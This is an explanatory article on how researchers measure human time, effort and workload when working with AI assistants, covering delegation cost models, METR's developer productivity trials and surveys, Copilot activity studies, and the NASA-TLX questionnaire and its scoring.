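# Measuring human effort and cognitive cost in human-AI collaboration

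## What is human effort in work with an AI assistant?

Human effort in work with an AI assistant is the time, actions, attention and mental work a person puts into a task while using the assistant. An AI assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes requests in ordinary language and either answers them or acts on them by searching the web, running commands or editing files. The assistant does part of the task, but the person still has to explain the task, answer questions about it and check whether the result is good. Researchers measure this effort because a tool can produce good work and still require more effort than it saves. Developers can also use the measurements to train an assistant to require less effort from its user.

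### From request to repair

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 180 people and six scenarios, one of which was buying a smart lock for a front door. The lock must open by keypad, be installed within a week, and give access to a neighbour who looks after the cat. Each requirement comes with a preference that the request leaves open, such as whether the buyer wants to install the lock themselves or have somebody else do it.

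Effort begins before the buyer types anything, with the decision to delegate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models that decision as a comparison of costs. Doing the work by hand costs *C_w*. Delegating it costs *C_v(s)* for checking, which depends on how thoroughly the person checks (*s*), plus an expected correction cost of (1 − *p_a*) · φ(*s*) · *C_w*. Here 1 − *p_a* is the chance that the AI gets it wrong, φ(*s*) is the chance that the check catches the error, and *C_w* is the cost of redoing the job. Suppose the errand takes an hour by hand, checking takes ten minutes, the assistant is right 80% of the time and the check catches nine errors in ten. Delegating then takes 10 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 60, or about 21 minutes. A buyer who doesn't check spends no time on checking or correction, but if the AI has ordered the wrong lock, it still arrives. The buyer also has to guess *p_a*,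 and one extension of the model lets people delegate on a mistaken guess.

The buyer next has to write the request, which means putting a vague wish into words and deciding which details matter. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) argues that AI shifts effort from producing material to deciding what to delegate, prompting and evaluating. Some people do most of the task themselves before they send the request. In the experiment behind *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a few participants who had to summarise a paragraph wrote their own summary first and then asked the AI to expand on it. Participants who copied and pasted finished in 66.2 seconds, against 102.0 for the others, but the difference in their effort ratings was not significant. Zheng and colleagues supplied a prewritten request, so their timings exclude this stage.

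Then the buyer waits. The wait for the lock was about ten seconds, but a coding agent (an assistant that carries out many steps on its own) can run for hours. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers at work and had them draw their own workflows. The developers distinguished waiting from monitoring, which requires attention because it meant reading the agent's reasoning and file changes as they appeared. Waiting took only clock time. One participant used it to plan the next job and hand that over too, and another watched YouTube.

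If the assistant asks about installation, the buyer has to read the question, weigh a trade-off that may not have come up before, and reply. Participants rated the extra effort as low, at 2.8 on a seven-point scale. However, the number of questions is a poor measure of the effort needed to answer them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that people who used an assistant trained to clarify requests answered fewer questions but wrote longer replies, and got better results.

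People also spend effort reading and checking the assistant's answers. Zheng and colleagues planted a mistake in two of the three answers each person saw, for example a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. People whose assistant had asked no questions reviewed an answer for 80.7 seconds on average, while people who had answered questions took 55.0 seconds. The two groups gave similar ratings of how mentally demanding the evaluation was, at 3.8 and 3.6 out of seven. The shorter review was not a clear saving, because the second group accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, against 39% in the first, and the 55.0 seconds exclude the time spent answering the questions. In programming, checking can take a large share of the time. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) describes 21 programmers using Copilot, a tool that suggests code as one types, who spent 34.3% of the session double-checking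 and editing suggestions.

A buyer who notices the delivery date has to repair the plan, either by telling the assistant or by ordering a different lock. The developers Park and colleagues observed had the same two options, and one changed the code by hand because that was faster than explaining the problem. A buyer who misses the date has to make the repair after the deadline has passed and the session is long over, so timing the conversation will not measure that effort.

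Effort at one stage also changes how much effort the next stage takes. Park and colleagues then analysed 102 Reddit threads in which developers described putting more work into the plan so that they could monitor less and correct less often. One wrote that with a tight enough plan, the whole job ran in a single pass. The researchers had picked the threads that discussed supervision most, so the sample is good evidence that developers use this strategy but doesn't reliably show how much effort it saves.

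### Demand, exertion, feeling and price

Studies use the word "effort" for at least four quantities, and much confusion comes from running them together.

- *Task demand* is a property of the job: three requirements to hold in mind while reading 200 words.
- *Exerted effort* is how hard the person actually works at it.
- *Felt effort* is the experience, which people report in ratings.
- The *price of effort* is what the person would give up to avoid it.

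Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, distinguish a task's demand from a person's exertion. The two usually rise together, because people work harder on harder tasks. But when the reward is too small or the task too difficult, people stop trying, and exertion falls even though demand doesn't. For example, someone who receives a 40-page plan from an assistant may skim it and click "accept". Demand is high and exertion is low, and a study that recorded only time would class the task as easy. The international ergonomics standard ISO 10075-1 makes a similar distinction. As *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains, "mental stress" covers the outside influences on a person, and "mental strain" is the immediate effect of those influences, which varies between people under the same conditions.

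Effort ratings can miss differences in how much money people will give up to avoid a task. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants practised the *N*-back, a memory task in which they saw letters one at a time and reported whether each matched the letter *N* places earlier. They then chose between repeating a hard version for $2.00 and the easiest version for less. After each choice, the researchers raised or lowered the smaller offer until the two options seemed about equally attractive. Pay depended on keeping up the effort, not on the score. Younger and older adults rated their effort on the 4-back almost identically, at 15.5 and 14.8 on a scale that ran to 21, but the younger group would forgo $1.02 to do the easy task instead, and the older group $1.60. The older adults also performed worse,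 but the age difference in the amount forgone remained after the researchers controlled for performance.

Felt effort also involves more than one feeling. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated their effort and discomfort during a demanding memory task. The two ratings were strongly correlated, but effort tended to fall over the task while discomfort rose, and only discomfort predicted whether people were willing to do the task again. If a product depends on people coming back, asking about discomfort may be more useful than asking about effort.

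### Mental workload and cognitive load

Most of the measurement tools come from research on *mental workload*, roughly the demand a task places on a person relative to their limited capacity. The concept developed in human factors research in the 1970s and 1980s, when early work focused on the load on pilots of automated aircraft. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, and Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022) collected 68 different ones in *Human Mental Workload*.

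Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, sort definitions of workload by where they locate it. Some put it in the task, as the demands on the operator, and others in the person, as the mental effort someone devotes relative to what they could devote. A smaller group ties it to performance, and Babaei and colleagues include here the ratio of the time a task needs to the time available. The most cited definitions mix all of these. Our lock buyer who skims the answer has a high workload if workload means demand and a low one if it means exertion. Under the time-ratio definition, the buyer's workload depends on how much time is left before the shop closes. Longo and colleagues propose a definition meant to cover everything, in which workload is the degree to which a task activates a finite pool of mental resources over time, given the surroundings and the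 characteristics of the person. This definition is difficult to dispute, but workload defined this way is also difficult to measure.

Mental workload is hard to define partly because engineers, psychologists and designers want to use the concept for different purposes. A deeper dispute is whether it exists at all. If it is a real but hidden state, like motivation, then questionnaire scores, heart rate and performance should all change together when a task gets harder. If the term only summarises what a particular instrument records, a questionnaire score and a heart-rate reading are different quantities with the same name. Babaei and colleagues point to several studies in which the measures diverge, which favours the second view. Two papers that both report "lower workload" may therefore not be reporting the same finding.

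The term *cognitive load* comes from research on learning, where cognitive load theory separates the intrinsic load of the material, the extraneous load of how it is presented, and the germane load of building lasting knowledge. A student learning recursion with a coding assistant might face all three, because recursion is hard, the assistant's explanation is badly laid out, and understanding the idea takes work. Only the effort caused by the bad layout is pure waste. A teacher would want to keep the work of understanding, whereas someone who just needs the script to run might be glad to avoid it.

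Many authors treat the terms as synonyms. Babaei and colleagues consider this a mistake, but *Modeling Cognitive Load as a Self-Supervised Brain Rate with Electroencephalography* defends the practice, arguing that nobody has formally established a difference. The distinction is worth keeping at least for assistants, because the two traditions disagree about when less is better. Ratings of mental effort are not enough to establish whether a person has learned anything, since a meta-analysis summarised in *Cognitive Load and Challenges in Self-regulation* found only a moderate relation between perceived mental effort and learning outcomes.

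### Why people avoid mental effort, and when they seek it

The standard view treats effort as a cost. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull formulated the "law of less work": when several courses of action bring the same reward, an animal gradually learns to take the least laborious. Economists and neuroscientists have built the same assumption into their models, and it seems to match experience. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) pooled 170 studies covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people, and found that greater mental effort was strongly associated with unpleasant feelings. The association was somewhat weaker in studies from Asia, but did not vary with the other 14 task and population characteristics examined. All 170 studies took the ratings of effort and unpleasant feelings from the same questionnaire, so people's answering habits may account for some of the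 association.

Yet people choose effortful activities such as climbing mountains and playing chess, which Inzlicht and colleagues call the effort paradox. People pay more for furniture they have assembled than for the same furniture ready-made, and those with a high "need for cognition" seek out and enjoy hard thinking. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* found that effort a task requires tends to feel bad, while effort a person decides to give tends to feel good. The feeling can also change during a task. *When do we experience effort?* describes a reader who struggles through a book-club novel, aware of the television. Half an hour later, the reader is absorbed in the book and no longer feels the effort, although the television is as attractive as before.

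A more radical proposal is that effort is neutral in itself, like money, and that people avoid only wasting it. Nathalie André, Roy Baumeister and colleagues argued this in 2026, and André made the case in Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*. Their main evidence is that people prefer the easier path when the rewards are equal, but not when the harder path offers a larger reward. But people would choose this way whether they disliked effort or merely took it into account. The ratings that David and colleagues pooled are evidence against neutrality, unless most of those tasks felt pointless to the people doing them.

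The dispute matters less for the design of assistants than it might seem. Explaining the same requirement for the third time is wasted effort on either account. But a person may want to choose the wording of a wedding speech themselves, and an assistant that saves them those minutes then takes away something they wanted to do.

### Measures and machine-learning terms

Nobody can read effort off a person directly. Researchers use a *proxy*, a quantity they can record that stands in for the one they care about. Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort*, reviewed the proxies in use and found no universal marker. In work with assistants there are five main families:

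- Time measures record how long the person spends on the task or on one stage of it.
- Interaction counts add up the things the person has to do, such as turns, keystrokes, edits or answers.
- Questionnaires collect the person's own ratings, most often on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six ratings.
- Measures of decision load look at how many choices the assistant leaves to the person, and how hard they are.
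- Sensors and second tasks look for strain in the body, for example in the pupils or the heart, or in how well the person can do something else at the same time.

Developers can also use these proxies to train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model generates many responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer who wants to spare people effort can reduce the reward each time the assistant asks a question. The model will then tend to ask fewer questions, whether or not they are worth asking.

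Training takes far more conversations than real people can supply, so developers often use a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the person. The simulated user can answer questions, but it doesn't lose time or get tired, so the developer has to decide how much effort each answer should count as. What a model learns this way can carry over to real people, as it did for the assistant in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. However, that assistant's users wrote longer replies, and counting questions would have missed this extra effort.

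## How is time measured, and what does it miss?

Time is the easiest of these proxies to record, and researchers use three versions of it. *Wall-clock time* runs from the start of a task to its end. *Active time* includes only the minutes when the person is working on the task. *Time by activity* divides active time among activities such as writing requests, reading answers and editing.

The choice between wall-clock time and active time can reverse a result. Suppose a developer spends five minutes describing a job to a coding agent, answers email for 50 minutes while the agent runs, and then checks its code for ten. The wall-clock time is 65 minutes and the active time is 15. If the job would have taken 40 minutes by hand, the agent made it slower by wall-clock time but faster by active time. Neither measure includes the half hour a colleague might spend two weeks later on a bug the check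 missed. Both also count ten minutes of reading unfamiliar code the same as ten minutes of routine typing, though the reading is probably more tiring.

### Expected and actual savings on simple tasks

*The efficiency-gain illusion* reports three studies of tasks that a person could do by hand in under five minutes, with 2,691 participants in total. The researchers preregistered all three, committing to their plans before collecting the data. They used 12 kinds of task, each with an easy version, such as adding 27 and 56, and a harder one, such as adding seven numbers. The assistant was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old, in a chat box under the answer field.

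In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to do four tasks either alone or with the assistant, and timed them with a hidden timer. Another sample of 600, which partly overlapped with the first, read the tasks and predicted how long they would take. They expected the assistant to save 55.7 seconds per task. It actually reduced the average time from 93.7 seconds to 86.2, a difference of 7.5 seconds that was not statistically significant. Their prediction for working alone was close, at 99.0 seconds. Most of the error was in their prediction for working with the assistant, which was 43.3 seconds, about half the actual time. They expected help from a highly intelligent fellow participant to save only about 11 seconds.

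The assistant made people slower on the easy versions, which took 70.2 seconds with it and 60.2 without. To explain this, the paper divides assisted time into three parts, *t_A* = *t_P* + *t_M* + *t_R*, which are the time spent writing the prompt, waiting for the model to respond, and reading and processing the response. Across all tasks, prompting took 48.7 seconds on average and processing took 37.6. Those two figures add up to the whole assisted time, so one of them presumably includes the wait. Prompting was slow even though participants pasted 41% of their prompts straight from the instructions. The assistant's effect on time also varied widely between tasks. It saved 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review but added 35 seconds to naming the colour that white and black make.

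Participants also rated their effort on a seven-point scale, using five of the six NASA-TLX questions. The average rating was 2.36 for people working alone and 1.74 for people using the assistant. This saving of 0.62 was about two-thirds of the 0.90 that the other sample had predicted, while the time saving was roughly an eighth of what was expected. The paper treats AI use on such tasks as inefficient, but someone who finishes ten seconds later and feels less strain may have got what they wanted.

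The ratings showed the opposite pattern in the two studies where participants chose whether to use the assistant. In the first, with 498 people, those who used it rated their effort slightly higher than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99). In the third, assistant users also took about seven seconds longer. But people who chose the assistant may have found the task harder to begin with. The second study ruled this out by assigning people at random, so it is better evidence of how the assistant affects effort.

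People also used the assistant more than predicted. When they could choose, they used it on 47% of tasks, while the people asked to predict said they would use it on 33%. On the easy versions, the figures were 38% and 20%.

The third study tested whether experience corrects these beliefs. Its 592 participants first did two tasks with AI, did two alone, or filled in a personality questionnaire, and then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. People who had started with AI chose it again 44.5% of the time, against 27.7% for people who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone. A little practice without AI did not reduce its use below that of the questionnaire group. The researchers measured the second choice minutes after the first and allow that inertia could explain the result, and it is unknown whether the habit lasts until the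 next day.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already found a gap of this kind among professionals doing longer tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had saved them 20%. They took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The result is now dated because the developers used tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

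The 19% comes from a regression:

log *T* = α + β · *AI* + δ · log *F* + ε

*T* is the time a task took, and *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. *F* is the developer's forecast, made before the coin flip, of how long the task would take without AI. β gives the effect of AI on tasks of equal expected length. The adjustment matters because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and comparing raw averages would have put the slowdown at 34%.

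Developers reported their own times, including the time they spent on changes after a colleague's review. On a subset of tasks with screen recordings, the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the developers' reports showed 24%. So developers could say fairly well how long a task had taken. But they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, and any estimate of time saved depends on that comparison.

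### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Six months later, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the new data gave an unreliable signal. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and the new recruits 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

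The main problem was the condition without AI. More developers than before declined to take part, because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. The developers who did join chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them said they held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Some developers left tasks undone when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to that condition.

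Letting developers choose which tasks to submit to a trial can distort its estimate of time saved. For example, a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to 15 minutes each, so it saves 135 minutes out of 600, or 22.5%. If the developer submits only the seven, even a perfectly run trial will measure no saving.

The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the pattern extends to the tasks that developers withheld from the trial, the trial understates the time AI saved. METR's earlier 2025 result may have the same bias to a smaller degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*,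 a participant in that earlier trial wrote that he had kept back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Agents also made the time records less reliable. Some developers worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

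A study can avoid refusals by dropping the no-AI condition that people refuse. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave everyone the same job of making a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants had eight hours of active human time and were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody could hold back a task or lose access to AI. However, the design compares one assistant with another, so it cannot show how much time either saves over working without AI. It also covers only one task, whose result is easy to score.

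### What people report about their own speed

Surveys avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI, because respondents only have to imagine doing so. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported doing their tasks three times as fast with AI. The same people gave lower estimates of how much more *value* they produced, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording.

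With AI, a researcher might build in an hour an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand. The speed-up on that task is large, but the researcher would never have spent a week on it, and the project gains little. People asked about speed therefore tend to report high figures when they use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

There are also reasons to doubt the value figures. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. The researchers examined seven respondents who had claimed gains of ten times or more, found public work for only two, and judged both claims overstated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. The survey is good evidence of what technical workers believe about AI, but it would be unwise to treat those beliefs as measurements,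 because developers in the 2025 trial misjudged the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points.

### Time by activity

Total task time can show that an assistant slowed somebody down, but not where the time went. *Reading Between the Lines* was an early attempt to measure how programmers spent their time with Copilot. Copilot's logs recorded only events, such as when a suggestion appeared or when the programmer accepted it, and the researchers divided each session into the segments between those events. Right after the task, each programmer watched a video of the session and labelled every segment with one of 12 activities, such as "waiting for suggestion" or "writing new functionality", which produced 3,137 labels. Thinking about and verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the session on average, more than any other activity. Together, the activities that existed only because of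 Copilot took 51.5%.

The labels also showed that a simpler measure, the time from when a suggestion appears to when the programmer accepts it, can miss much of the time spent checking. Programmers sometimes accepted code at once and planned to check it later, either to see it with proper highlighting or because the next suggestion would complete it. For those suggestions, average checking time was 3.25 seconds by the simpler measure, but 15.21 seconds when checking after acceptance was included. Programmers later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked before accepting. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean that programmers have postponed checking and editing the code.

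METR used a similar method in its 2025 trial, except that researchers did the labelling. Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI available, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. The 9% is well below the Copilot figure, but METR's developers could choose not to use the AI and did some tasks without it.

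The labellers in the two studies also had different information. A programmer labelling their own session can remember whether they paused to check a suggestion or to plan the next function, at least when the session lasted 12 minutes, while an outsider watching a recording sees only that nothing moved. METR's developers had more of this idle time on tasks where they could use AI. Some of it was rest, since one developer said he spent the waits on Twitter, but developers may have spent some of it thinking.

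### Counting a person's minutes across several agents

Researchers can estimate active time from coding agents' logs, without a stopwatch or video. In a note on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once even if the person was directing three agents in it, because adding up the three sessions separately would have recorded 30 minutes of work in ten.

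The rule can overcount or undercount time. It counts a one-word approval as 10 minutes and 20 minutes of silently reading an agent's code as nothing. It also treats 10 minutes spent on three agents the same as 10 minutes spent on one, although dividing attention takes extra effort.

METR then divided the time each day's work would have taken without AI by the active time. To estimate the time without AI, an *LLM judge*, a language model that stands in for a human rater, read summaries of the transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to 13 times for another. The person with the highest savings had more than two agents running at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Trials that assign tasks one at a time, as METR's did, would not measure whatever people gain by running several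 agents at once.

But only half of that ratio was recorded, and the other half is the judge's estimate. On just 34 examples, the judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones, and usually too high. When staff estimated their own savings on a few days, every figure was lower than the judge's. People had also used the agents for work they would otherwise have skipped, which was also a problem with the dashboard. METR treats its figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, and that seems right.

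A large saving on one activity also shrinks when it is spread over a whole job. METR (2026) models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else:

*U* = [β · *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*U* is the overall speed-up, β the share of time spent coding before AI, *g* the speed-up in coding, and σ how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Suppose coding took half the researcher's time and is now four times as fast. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions (σ = 0), an eight-hour job shrinks to five hours, an overall speed-up of 1.6. If the researcher can profitably switch towards coding (σ = 2), the overall speed-up is 2.5. METR tested a range of values for σ because nobody knows the right one for AI research, so even a perfect record of coding time would leave the overall saving uncertain.

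### Later repair and tiring minutes

Most studies stop timing when the task is finished, and what counts as finished varies. Unlike most, the 2025 METR trial also counted the time developers spent on changes after a colleague had reviewed their code. This averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial did not count the reviewer's time or time spent on any bugs found months later.

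Company records cover a longer period. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. These records have no comparison group, so other changes at the companies may explain part of the growth. They still suggest that timing only the developer's own task misses work that falls to reviewers, or to whoever is on call when the code fails.

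Developers in METR's first trial were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they kept using it, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the study ended. One explanation is that they wrongly believed it was saving them time. Another is that they accepted slower work because it was less tiring, a benefit that completion times don't measure. In interviews, one developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort" and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, while a third noticed no difference in effort.

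## What does the NASA-TLX questionnaire measure?

Researchers usually measure how demanding a task felt with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), because timing the task can't show this. After finishing a task, a person rates it on six scales, and the researcher usually combines the ratings into one number between 0 and 100. Most papers present this number as the person's workload, but the ratings cover quite different things, including how well the task went and how annoyed the person was.

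### Origin and scales

The questionnaire came out of a three-year research programme on the workload of pilots and other operators. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988) starts from the problem that people mean different things by "workload". When researchers asked for a single overall rating, one person might rate the difficulty of the task and another their own effort, and the researchers could not tell which from the number. Ratings therefore varied widely among people who did the same task under the same conditions.

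Hart and Staveland drew on 16 experiments, from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulations, in which people rated their overall workload and nine possible components of it. They reduced the nine components to six. Stress overlapped with almost everything else, so they dropped it and kept frustration. They merged mental and physical effort into one scale, a decision they called arbitrary, and split task difficulty into mental and physical demand. They also dropped fatigue because people seemed to regard it as separate from workload, although few of the experiments were designed to cause fatigue. The questionnaire therefore has no scale for the fatigue someone might feel after a day of supervising coding agents.

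| Scale | What the person rates | 0 means | 100 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering or searching the task required | Low | High |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it required | Low | High |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure its pace created | Low | High |
| Performance | How successful the person was, and how satisfied with the result | Good | Poor |
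| Effort | How hard the person had to work to perform at that level | Low | High |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed the person felt | Low | High |

Three of these scales concern the demands of the task, one concerns exertion and one concerns feelings. None measures the price of effort.

In a validation study, six men did 13 tasks, and their ratings on the six scales accounted for 78% to 90% of the variation in the overall workload they reported. Mental demand and effort correlated most strongly with the overall rating (0.84 each), and performance correlated least (0.46). So the scales cover most of what people mean by workload. But the study compared ratings with other ratings by the same six people, which is weak evidence that the scores correspond to anything else. The development work was also thin by later standards. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)*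 (2025), an entry in a catalogue that checks questionnaires against guidelines for developing them, rates it at 38%.

### Two ways to compute the score

The original procedure has a second step, in which the person compares the scales in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. Six scales make 15 pairs. The number of times the person picks a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. If *r* is the rating on a scale and *w* its weight, the two scores are:

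Weighted TLX = Σ(*w* · *r*) / 15

Raw TLX = Σ*r* / 6

Suppose someone has just edited a long document with an assistant and gives these answers:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 260 | 15 | 820 |

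The Raw TLX is 260 / 6, or 43.3, and the weighted score is 820 / 15, or 54.7. Much of the gap comes from physical demand, which is low in nearly all desk work. It lowers the Raw TLX but has a weight of zero in the weighted score.

The choice of score can also change which of two assistants looks easier to use. Suppose the same person tries a second assistant and rates it 50 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 40 for temporal demand, 50 for performance, 50 for effort and 70 for frustration. Its Raw TLX is 45.0, slightly worse than the first assistant's 43.3, but with the same weights as before, its weighted score is 49.3, clearly better than the first assistant's 54.7.

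Researchers have mostly stopped using the weights. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) looked at 29 studies that compared the weighted score with the unweighted one, called Raw TLX. Raw TLX was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". Babaei and colleagues criticize the weights more strongly, because a task's main source of workload can never count for more than a third of the score (5 out of 15), however much it dominates the task. The weights were supposed to reduce the variation between people, but a 1991 analysis found that averaging several ratings had achieved this without them.

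The pairwise comparisons also annoy people. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) measured the workload of filling in the questionnaire itself. The full version was slightly more demanding than a shortened one, mainly because participants found the procedure frustrating and less because it took longer.

Researchers who report weighted scores should state when they collected the weights. Hart and Staveland wanted the weights collected after the task, because weights based on people's general idea of workload had not made the score much more sensitive. Yet Hart's 2006 paper describes collecting them at the start of a study, based on each participant's personal definition of workload.

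### High, low and reversed scores

Our editor's Raw TLX of 43.3 is close to the average of 42 in a review of 556 papers. That average varied with the field, the technology, the region and whether the study took place in a laboratory. For example, Hertzum's *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?* reports an average of 49 for clinicians in real-life settings. The 1,173 scores in another review ranged from about 6 to 88. Two groups in that review who had done nothing but wait scored 12.0 and 14.8, so a person who sits idle while an agent runs will probably not score zero either.

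Nobody has established a score above which workload is too high. Hart thought in 2006 that the field was a long way from such a "redline", because people rate tasks relative to other tasks they have in mind. Equal gaps between scores may not represent equal differences in workload. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload increases, so a task that scores 80 is not necessarily a third more demanding than one that scores 60.

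NASA-TLX ratings also depend on how they are collected. When Hart and Staveland had people rate the same tasks on paper and on a computer, the computer ratings averaged 7 points higher. The pattern across tasks was almost identical (correlation 0.94), and ratings repeated four weeks later correlated at 0.83 with the first round. This suggests the questionnaire is fairly dependable for comparing conditions within one study, as long as everyone fills it in the same way. A 7-point gap between two separate studies could come entirely from a difference in format.

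The performance scale can also cause errors because it runs from good to poor, while the other five run from low to high. Someone who did well should mark a low number. If our editor misreads the scale and marks 70 instead of 30, the Raw TLX rises from 43.3 to 50.0 even though the task has not changed. Hart and Staveland worried about this confusion when people gave their ratings aloud without seeing the scale. In the doctoral dissertation *Tipping the Scales*, Taylor (2026) found that the reversed scale contributes to confusion and wrong answers.

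### How researchers alter and misreport it

Babaei and colleagues reviewed how researchers use the questionnaire at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Among 270 papers from 2011 to 2020 that measured mental workload, only two used a different instrument. The reviewers then examined a random sample of 75 papers closely. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but many of the papers had a problem that would make their scores hard to compare with anybody else's:

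- Fourteen changed the scales, for example to seven or ten points. Some may have done so by accident, because a description that NASA published mentions seven-point scales.
- Five added scales of their own, such as satisfaction or annoyance.
- Six used only some of the six scales, and two of the papers reported mental demand alone. Mental demand concerns the task and leaves out the person's exertion.
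- Only 16 stated whether they had used the raw or the weighted score, and only five said whether participants answered on paper or on a screen.

The papers also used 22 different terms for what they had measured, including "task difficulty", "cognitive load" and "effort". The same practices appear in studies of AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* used five questions and a seven-point scale. This changed format did little harm to the comparison between its own groups, but its averages can't be compared with the reference value of 42.

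### A test with 98 people

Babaei and colleagues also tested the questionnaire on a typical laboratory task. Online participants typed sentences using only the space bar. Groups of letters lit up one after another, and participants pressed the bar when the right group was lit. Each group stayed lit for one second for half the participants and for half a second for the others. Everyone typed in two rounds, one after an easy memory task and one after a hard one. After each round they filled in the Raw TLX and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ), which has 17 questions about specific kinds of processing, such as short-term memory or recognising speech. The researchers had usable data from 98 people.

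The correlation between TLX and MRQ scores was only 0.23, although people who score high on one should score high on the other if both measure workload. In a further analysis, the TLX ratings varied together as one group and the MRQ ratings as several others, which suggests that the two questionnaires measure different things. These results don't show which of them is wrong, if either is. Several MRQ questions concern faces, touch or tone of voice, which have little to do with typing with one key.

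The Raw TLX also failed to distinguish the fast version from the slow one. Scores averaged 48 on the supposedly harder version and 52 on the easier one, and the difference was not significant. The MRQ did not distinguish them either. Babaei and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires may not be sensitive enough for this kind of task, and point out that most studies at the conference have far fewer participants.

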